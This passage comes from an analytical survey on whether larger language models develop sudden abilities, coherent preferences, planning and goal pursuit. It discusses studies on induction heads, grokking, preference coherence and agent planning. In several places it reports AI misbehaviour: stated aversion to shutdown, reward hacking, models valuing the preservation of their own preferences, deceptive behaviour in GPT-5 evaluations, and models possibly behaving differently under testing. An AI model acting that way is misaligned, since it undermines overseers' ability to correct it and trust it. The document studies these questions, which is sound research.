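Models with only one layer never made this transition, since the mechanism needs two steps in sequence. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a head could use the previous token directly, one-layer models made the transition too. Removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, but for large models the evidence was only correlational. Induction heads don't explain all in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that accuracy on tasks taught by a few examples began to rise when induction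 heads appeared, but continued to rise gradually for the rest of training. Another kind of head appeared much later and also strengthened gradually.

When induction heads form depends on the training procedure and the data. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a simple equation predicts the timing from the length of the passages and the number processed at a time. Model size does not affect the prediction. The text must also repeat pairs of words often and reliably enough. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found no burst of special examples that might have triggered the sudden change. The most influential examples occurred evenly throughout training, which suggests that the change resulted from steady accumulation.

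Size did matter in a related experiment, which tested whether models answered particular prompts correctly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the runs at 160 and 410 million parameters learned it, while some smaller ones never did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct answer rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. When the researchers imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later copy on the earlier one, they recovered most of the improvement without further training, which is good evidence that learning those patterns caused the jump.

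### Delayed generalisation on modular addition

A network can also change suddenly without growing. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered these perfectly but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose rapidly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

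By examining the weights, the researchers worked out the method that the network had learned. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds numbers by combining rotations. For each possible answer c to the sum a + b, it computes roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

When c is the correct answer, all five cosines equal 1 and the score is 5. For other answers the waves partly cancel. If c is off by one, for example, the score is about −2. (The actual network gives the waves slightly different weights.)

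Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and measure how much of this method was already in place. They calculated how well the network performed using only those frequencies, and how badly it performed on its training examples without them. These progress measures revealed three stages:

- For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training examples and made no use of the five frequencies.
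- From 1,400 to 9,400, the general method gradually took shape. Performance on unseen pairs did not improve, because the memorised answers still interfered.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the network lost the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that penalises large weights, drove this because the general method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never generalised. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and performance on practised and unseen pairs improved together.

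The visible jump therefore came at the end of a long and fairly steady process. But nobody could have used the progress measures as a warning, because the researchers had to understand the finished method before they could define the measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, reports that researchers still usually derive such measures this way.

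### Forecasting abilities

Researchers have become better at forecasting abilities they already know how to measure. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that tests a model on a problem repeatedly until it succeeds. This can detect success rates too low for an ordinary test, and researchers can use the rates of small models to predict those of larger ones.

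Some abilities can now be forecast within a single training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. In every one, the attention head that records the previous token formed before the induction ability appeared. The timing of the head's formation predicted when the ability would appear, usually 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of the training run. In all 15 runs held back for testing, the ability appeared within the predicted interval. The method also raised no false alarms on 15 other networks that never acquired the ability, ten of them trained on a language with no repetition and five with only one layer.

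Howe then designed an artificial language in which recording the previous token was useful for its own sake. In this language, the warning sign gave false alarms, appearing in all ten networks that could not develop the full ability. Combining it with an early change in behaviour removed the false alarms. The method therefore depends on knowing the mechanism well, and Howe tested its forecasts only on small models and one kind of ability. Nobody has a comparable method for abilities that researchers have not thought of or whose mechanisms they do not understand.

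The dispute has narrowed since 2023. Strict scoring and small tests explain many of the reported jumps, but some still appear when performance is measured on a continuous scale. Researchers have identified the internal change behind a few of these. The evidence has gone most strongly against the idea that each ability appears at a fixed number of parameters, because the number required varies with the data, the length of training, the architecture and chance.

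### Abilities and goals

The abilities whose mechanisms are known all serve the training objective. Induction heads help a model predict text that repeats itself, and they do not form when the training text contains no repetition. The modular addition network learned to add because its training rewarded correct sums. Neither ability appeared without being trained for, even though nobody designed the mechanism behind it.

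The closest thing to a sudden change of aim is an experiment by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt that Nanda and colleagues cite. Increasing the number of parameters by as little as 30% led to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the reward its designers wrote without doing what they wanted. The extra parameters helped the system exploit the reward, but the reward itself came from the designers.

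Having an ability also does not imply having a goal. A model that can add three-digit numbers need not prefer one outcome to another, and an induction head will continue a text whatever its content, even if it is a shutdown notice. Sudden abilities can still be dangerous, because a person might misuse them or a system that already has a goal might use them to pursue it. Olsson and colleagues also thought that in-context learning could one day provide the mechanism for a learned optimiser, whether or not it does so now. A jump in test scores cannot show that this has happened. Showing it would take evidence about what models choose and pursue, including evidence for the later claim that preferences also go through a phase transition as models grow.

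## Whether larger models have more coherent goals, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write multiple-choice questions about how an AI system might behave, then asked models of different sizes those questions. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the finding that larger models, and models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback, can show a stronger aversion to being shut down. They can also become more likely to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted that many different goals would lead an agent to want to stay switched on, so the shutdown finding looked like early evidence that models develop instrumental goals as they get larger.

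Multiple-choice answers show what a model will say when asked, and researchers can track them as models grow, but the reasons for the answers are harder to establish. A larger model may be playing a character, since larger models are better at writing in character and fiction is full of machines that resist being switched off. It may tend to agree with people and pick the answer it expects the questioner to favour. Or it may have a preference that would also influence its actions as an agent. All three would lead to the same answer, and the choice has no consequences for the model. The part of the effect that came from extra post-training is also not evidence about the effect of size.

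Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared what models say about their preferences with what they choose. In four areas of medical diagnosis, they asked each model how likely each possible condition was and what it would decide. They then worked out how bad each kind of error would have to be to best explain the model's decisions. For example, if a model recommends treatment whenever the chance of a disease is above 10%, it acts as if missing the disease were nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Many models were fairly consistent by this measure, but they had significant weaknesses in reporting the preferences their decisions implied and in adopting those a user specified.

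### Choices among 500 outcomes

Preference coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes, without cycles like those of the pizza customer in Yudkowsky's example. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested it on 18 open and 5 proprietary language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They showed the models two outcomes at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the answers "A" and "B".

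The researchers usually put each prompt to a model ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders. This gave them a probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which the value of an outcome varies randomly around an average:

$$\text{chance of choosing X over Y} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_X - m_Y}{\sqrt{v_X + v_Y}}\right)$$

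Here m is an outcome's average value, v is the variance of that value, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If both variances are 0.5, a difference of 2 between the averages gives a probability of about 98%, a difference of 0.5 gives 69%, and a difference of 0.1 gives 54%. When the formula predicts a model's choices well, one set of values can summarise those choices.

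The formula's accuracy rose steadily with model capability. More capable models also had clearer preferences between outcomes and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%.

For comparison, a model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are cycles. Now suppose that a model has a perfectly consistent ranking but picks the higher-ranked outcome of each pair only with probability q. The chance of a cycle is then

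$$q^2(1-q) + q(1-q)^2 = q(1-q)$$

The rate is 25% when q is 0.5, 9% when it is 0.9 and about 1% when it is 0.99. A rate below 1% therefore requires both a consistent ranking and reliable choices. But by the same formula, the rate can fall from 9% to 1% with no change in the ranking, if larger models just give the smaller models' usual answer more reliably.

Other tests checked whether the values behave like those of an agent with goals. Mazeika and colleagues offered models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and found that more capable models valued a lottery closer to the average value of its prizes. In 20 two-step scenarios, these models also tended to value an intermediate state according to the outcomes it made likely. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work lower the chance of promotion. The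 researchers also asked open-ended questions, including which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

The evidence on instrumental goals was mixed. More capable models placed a lower value on futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, which resembles a goal of preserving their aims. But they were also more averse to gaining power by coercion, and their moderate preference for other kinds of power did not grow with capability. Mazeika and colleagues note that none of this shows models actively resisting changes to their values.

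### Objections to the preference study

One objection is that even the best models sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome it stood for, which looks more like a habit than a preference. Mazeika and colleagues replied that a model with no preference still has to give an answer, and that always giving the same letter is a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o, for instance, chose "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. They also averaged over the two orders, so that "always A" counted as 50–50. Across many models, this made the fitted values much better at predicting choices held back from the fitting.

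The reply works well for GPT-4o, where the habit appears between two clear preferences. It is less convincing for weak models. A model that answers "A" because it cannot follow the question also scores 50–50, and choices near 50–50 produce many cycles. Some of the measured growth in coherence may therefore reflect a growing ability to read and compare the options. Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rare as models grow.

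Another problem is that the prompt asks which state of the world a model would prefer, without saying that choosing one outcome prevents the other. A model could reasonably treat it as a question about which piece of news would be more welcome. This matters for the study's most widely quoted result, that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The figure comes from fitting a curve to answers about hypothetical outcomes, and GPT-4o never had to decide whom to save. Mazeika and colleagues did find that the rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version changed little across seven languages, several phrasings and different labels for the options, or when the question followed a long software task. But stable answers to this kind of question are weak evidence about what a model would do if its choice had consequences.

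The study also cannot isolate the effect of size. Many of its charts order the models by their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and that score depends on training data and post-training as well as parameter count. Parameter count probably does contribute, since the models include families such as Qwen2.5, whose versions have similar training and range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. But all the models on the study's list are chat models, so they had all been through post-training.

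Two further results suggest that the preferences come from training. As models became more capable, their values became more alike, even between models from different companies. Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because the companies train on much of the same text. The researchers also retrained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 of these questions, using the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. With no change in parameter count, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions outside the training set.

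### The claim of a phase transition

Pierucci and colleagues draw a conclusion from these results that the original study does not support. They correctly report that coherence increases with scale. But they then cite the examples of suddenly appearing abilities that Wei and colleagues collected in 2022, call this pattern a phase transition, and suggest that models "suddenly develop coherent internal structures" at critical sizes. They later write, "Capability phase transitions can unlock preference coherence that was never directly trained."

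Mazeika and colleagues reported no such transition. They wrote that the accuracy of the fitted values "steadily increases with scale" and that the probability of a cycle "decreases sharply", but they identified no threshold size at which coherence begins. Scores on the skills that Wei and colleagues listed do not show whether preferences change in the same way.

A gradual trend can in this way come to be described as a complexity threshold when one paper cites another. Pierucci and colleagues needed only the gradual trend, because their proposal to govern groups of AI agents through rules and sanctions would be just as relevant if coherence grew slowly.

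### Value ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argued that fitting values to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. If a model has coherent values, it should also respond sensibly when an outcome becomes better or worse. For example, if it prefers A to B, it should also prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B. If it chooses B over A+, its preferences are circular: A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+.

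The researchers took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions, from worst to best. In one ladder, a person feels happy for ten minutes. The bottom step is faint contentment, the original outcome is in the middle, and the top step is happiness more intense than any the person has felt before. An AI model wrote the ladders, and the researchers revised some. A different model then checked the order of the steps, and the researchers dropped the ladders that failed.

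In the first part of the test, a model chooses between two steps of the same ladder. In the second, it compares each of the ladder's seven steps with the same outside alternative, 20 times per step. The chance that it chooses the ladder's outcome should never fall from one step to the next. Comparing each ladder with 30 such alternatives gave 3,000 seven-point curves per model.

In the first part, models chose the better of two steps 97.3% of the time on average. But in the second part, only 59.5% of the curves never fell. In one example from the slides for *Incoherent Values?*, models chose between increasingly intense happiness for a person and saving one alligator from death. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a post-trained Chinese model, became less likely to choose the person's happiness at two points as it grew more intense, including the last step to the most intense happiness.

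The passing score is strict in the same way as the arithmetic tests that produced jumps, because one small fall in a curve's six steps is enough to fail it. If each step independently had a 92% chance of not falling, about 61% of curves would pass. At 80%, only 26% would. Two other measurements indicate that most of the failures were local. The average curve fitted a steady trend closely, and a model's choices could be predicted fairly well from the step's position on the ladder. Ajayi and colleagues accept that the models responded to improvements, but argue that their choices still do not form a fully ordered set of values.

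The results for models tested both with and without reasoning, meaning written working before the answer, show no simple relation to size:

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

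Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized version did best both with and without reasoning, and the smallest version with reasoning beat both larger ones without it. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 60.0%, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that training small models on the outputs of larger ones, a common practice, makes them more consistent, but they did not test this directly. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model, but it lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score by almost nine percentage points.

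A model can also get a high score if its choices don't change along the ladder, because a level curve never falls. A model that always chose the alligator would pass. Sometimes that choice is sensible, since a person might think no amount of brief happiness is worth a life. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also notably flat curves. With reasoning on, only 58% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend, compared with 77% for the average model.

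The largest gap in the study is between GLM-4.5's base model, which scored 10.1%, and its post-trained version, which scored 79.5% without reasoning. The size of this gap depends heavily on the scoring, so it does not by itself show that post-training matters far more than parameters. The researchers scored the base model differently, using the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. These probabilities almost never tie, so a curve fails if it dips even slightly. Post-trained models usually gave the same answer on every trial, which produces many level stretches, and those pass. On the other two measures of trend, the base model did slightly better than the post-trained one, with 87.4% of its curves showing a reliable trend, against 79.1%. Post-training probably did make the choices more decisive, which fits the view that it selects one character from the many a base model can imitate.

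Ajayi and colleagues also found that scores varied by subject. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% for ladders about life and species, 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This explanation is plausible, but the set contained only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

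### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They asked whether more capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. To measure this, they gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

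$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is B. A model that answers C every time has only bias, while one that answers A, C and D about equally often has a good deal of variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

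$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it can rise even when a model's bias and variance both fall. For example, a weak model with a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 has a total error of 0.40 and an error-incoherence of 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. A stronger model with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.04 has a total error of 0.06 but an error-incoherence of 0.04/0.06 = 0.67.

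The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family at sizes of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk from Perez and colleagues' set. In all of them, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much more inconsistent, although about as many were correct. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain that result, but the nature of the questions still could. A short argument may lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while longer arguments can reach any of them.

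The results for size were mixed. The researchers grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On easy questions, larger models made more consistent errors. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Larger models were more accurate in every group, but on the hardest questions their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their error.

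In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, and again their bias fell faster than their variance. They concluded that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The experiment studied a learned optimiser directly, but because the networks were given optimisation to copy, it leaves open whether making a network larger would turn it into an optimiser if it were not trained to be one.

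Inconsistent errors are also easier to reduce than consistent ones. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. For the stronger model in the example above, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.04 to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 0.67 to 0.33. An agent usually can't do this with its actions, because an action such as deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged.

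### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The first version of the paper called its measure "incoherence". RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that in ordinary English, an incoherent agent cannot pursue a goal effectively. By the paper's definition, a superhuman system that almost never made a mistake would be highly incoherent if its few mistakes were random. A rock would be perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time.

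RobertM also disputed the paper's summary of its results, arguing that larger models were as consistent as smaller ones or more so in most of the experiments on size. For the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. He added that a small network that misses the target because it lacks ability is not pursuing a different target, so bias in the optimiser experiment is weak evidence about misaligned goals. Finally, he objected that the paper ignored systems that might behave well during tests in order to act differently later. Such a system might make few errors of any kind while researchers were watching.

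A co-author of the paper replied in the comments, agreed with some of these points and said that the team was revising the paper and its blog post. The co-author accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The current paper uses "error-incoherence", and in the current blog post Hägele and colleagues describe its relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". They also say that their method needs tasks with a known correct result, which limits what they can learn from it about open-ended or hidden goals.

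Other commenters were divided. One defended the study, arguing that a common theory of AI risk predicts consistent failures. According to the theory, a system's competence carries over to new situations better than its intended goal does, so the system should fail by skilfully pursuing something else. Mostly random failures would be some evidence against this. Another commenter pointed out that random behaviour is often the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses each option a third of the time, and a measure that treats all variation as noise would count this as a defect.

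The defence is partly convincing, because the measure can distinguish a system that repeats the same wrong choice from one that does not. But a repeated wrong choice on a science question is more likely to come from a false belief than from an unwanted goal. The study's evidence about goals is therefore indirect, and the direction of the effect of size varies by task.

### Effort towards a given goal

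A model may also fail at a task because it does not use abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built a measure that separates this from a lack of ability:

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

R<sub>actual</sub> is the model's average result on a task, R<sub>random</sub> is the result of acting at random, and R<sub>full</sub> is the result the model could get by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model is fully goal-directed, even if it does the task imperfectly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

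In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of around 10%, so repeated measurements help. To estimate R<sub>full</sub>, the researchers first asked the model just to estimate a block's height and recorded how far off it was. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers 17.5, and the model's 16.5. The model's goal-directedness is then 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

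The other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random disturbances, and to do all of this without knowing the blocks' heights in advance. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

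Ability and goal-directedness were not strongly related. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower from instructions, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it. The most goal-directed models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model Google designed for speed and low cost. The models ranked similarly across the four tasks and in another test that measured how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, but it still performed below the level its abilities allowed.

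The study tested models without extended reasoning, and developers have since trained models much more heavily to complete long tasks, so its scores are out of date. The distinction between having an ability and using it still applies. The study also measured only the pursuit of goals stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that a model that stops measuring early might be following another aim from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

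### Different properties with the same name

The studies appear to disagree about whether larger models are more coherent, but they measured different things:

| Study | What it measured | Relation to size or ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Whether choices among fixed outcomes fit one ranking | More capable models are more coherent, with a gradual rise |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Whether choices respond consistently to improvements | No consistent trend |
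| Hägele and colleagues | Share of error that varies between tries | Falls with size on easy questions, level or rising on the hardest |
| Everitt and colleagues | Use of available ability towards a given goal | Only weakly related to ability |

The first two results can both be true of the same model. Three outcomes picked at random from a list that includes a kayak and an asteroid strike usually differ greatly in value, so a model will rank them the same way almost every time. Neighbouring steps on a ladder differ only slightly. The Thurstonian formula makes a choice nearly certain when the values differ by 2, and close to a coin toss when they differ by 0.1. A model could therefore produce cycles in fewer than 1% of random triples and still fail a large share of the ladder curves, since a curve needs six small differences to come out in the right order.

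The other two properties can also vary separately. Someone with settled values may give a different wrong answer each time they attempt a hard physics problem, so their errors would have high variance. A lazy builder may know exactly which tower would be best but not bother to measure the blocks. Conversely, a chess program uses all its ability to try to win, but has no preference between a kayak and a pet parrot.

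The coherence argument about AI risk needs models to have something close to the consistent preferences that Mazeika and colleagues studied, but in actions that have real effects. Their study provides the best available evidence of a link between model growth and consistent preferences. It supports the claim that size or capability enables coherence in post-trained models, but not the claim that there is a critical size. To separate the effect of parameter count from that of training, researchers would need to give models of several sizes the same data and post-training, and compare their choices in tasks where the choices have consequences. The Qwen3 models come closest to sharing the same data and post-training, but Hägele and colleagues used them to measure the consistency of errors, and found that the effect of size changed direction with the difficulty of the question.

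## How training and deployment produce goal pursuit and autonomy, 2023 to 2026

The coherence studies measured the choices of models that were nearly all finished assistants, so they could not show which stage of development had produced those choices. Developers turn a text predictor into an agent in several steps, most of which supply either a goal or a better means of pursuing one.

### From text predictor to agent

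Much pretraining text is by or about people who want something. They ask for refunds, argue on forums and invent characters who plot against each other. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that a network can predict such text better if it infers what the writer believes and wants. To continue a half-finished letter of complaint to an airline, for example, it helps to represent that the writer wants their money back. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to represent many people's goals without committing it to any of them, so the same model will write the airline's refusal just as readily as the complaint.

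In *Role play with large language models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggested that a model keeps many possible characters open while the conversation narrows them down. They illustrated this with a guessing game in which someone asks a model to think of an object, asks questions about it and then asks for the answer. If the person returns to the same point in the conversation and asks again, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one.

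Post-training narrows them much further, usually to a helpful assistant. It can matter more than size for whether a model does what people ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GLM-4.5 scored higher on the value ladders after post-training, which may be another sign that this stage settles a character, although the scoring exaggerated the difference. The character is not completely stable. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models drifted from their usual character over long sessions, and complied with harmful requests more readily the further they had drifted.

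The next step is reinforcement learning on long tasks. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, trained GLM-5.3 in simulated workspaces where the model attempts assigned tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In a common form of this training, the model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights θ after each attempt by an amount proportional to

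$$(R-\bar R)\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

R is the attempt's reward, and R̄ is the average reward over all attempts at that task. π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the model takes action a<sub>t</sub> after everything that has happened so far, s<sub>t</sub>. If two of eight attempts succeed and receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Training makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, whether it helped, made no difference or broke a rule that the scoring program did not check.

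This training favours whatever gets a task finished, including persistence, checking work and recovering from errors, but it can also favour cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully, or models will settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

The last step is to put the model inside software that lets it act:

1. The software gives the model its instructions, the user's task and a list of tools.
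2. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as running a program.
3. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
4. The model reads the record and writes its next request, and so on until it finishes or reaches a limit.

The task stays in the record, so it can still direct the model hundreds of steps later. When the record grows too long, notes saved in a memory file can preserve the important parts. Without this loop, the same model would answer once and stop. The wording of the task also affects how the model behaves. The safety organisation Apollo Research reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that goals in the instructions significantly influenced how often GPT-5 behaved deceptively.

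Size helps at each step because a larger model predicts people better and makes fewer mistakes over a long task. But a base model of any size does nothing until software runs it to generate text, and it has no task until someone provides one.

### Plans inside networks

An agent that finishes a long task might be planning ahead or reacting well to each situation. To find out which, researchers look for information about future actions inside the network. They often use a probe, a small separate model trained to read one kind of information from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but to show that the network uses it, researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

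*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. The researchers removed the search and used only the network, which chooses a move in a single pass. They gave it puzzles whose solution was a move, the opponent's reply and a second move. A probe of the network's internal activity could identify the second move with 92% accuracy before the network had played the first. They also replaced the network's activity at single squares with activity from a slightly different position. Changes at the square where the second move would end disrupted the choice of the first move unusually strongly. Leela's training had rewarded the network for matching the choices of a slower program that did search ahead, so a network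 that looked ahead internally would score well.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Training rewarded the network for putting boxes on marked squares and completing puzzles, with a small penalty for each step. Using probes on the network's activity, the researchers could read, for each square, the direction from which the player would later arrive and the direction in which it would push a box. When they wrote a different route into that activity, the agent tended to follow it.

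Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a network of the same type sometimes walked in circles before a hard puzzle. The circling gave the network more time to compute and became less common when the researchers provided extra computation at the start. The network has only 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than any modern language model, but its architecture lets it repeat its computation several times before each move. Planning therefore requires a task that rewards it and an architecture that can carry it out, but not great size.

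*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known evidence of planning in a language model. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted one for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". Nobody had trained the model specifically to plan rhymes, but pretraining had rewarded it for predicting verse, and a network can predict a line of verse more easily if it represents how the line will end.

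Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The agent, an open OpenAI model called GPT-OSS-20B, had to cross a grid of squares to a goal given in the prompt. Grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and some were mazes. The agent chose worse moves on larger grids and in denser mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

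In another test, the agent had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. But after the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent learned in training to associate keys with progress, since keys usually mean progress in games. This is a small example of training pulling an agent away from its assigned goal, though it still nearly always reached that goal.

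The probes recovered an approximate map of the grid from the agent's internal activity. They placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even on the largest grids. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the agent's own map, which means many errors came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But some of this agreement would occur by chance, because the agent had only four possible moves.

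Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once from its internal activity. After the agent had reasoned in writing, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activity therefore contained some information about a plan, but only a rough one.

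Altering the agent's internal activity gave weaker evidence than in the Sokoban study. It affected the agent's choices only when the researchers changed every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The probes detected a map and part of a plan, but it remains unclear how much the agent relied on them. Arghal and colleagues tested only one model, so their results cannot show how planning changes with model size.

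In all four cases, planning served something that training had rewarded or a prompt had assigned. This fits the theory that training produces learned optimisers when search helps with the task. However, finding a rhyme two seconds ahead is very different from pursuing an objective across many situations.

### Goals nobody intended

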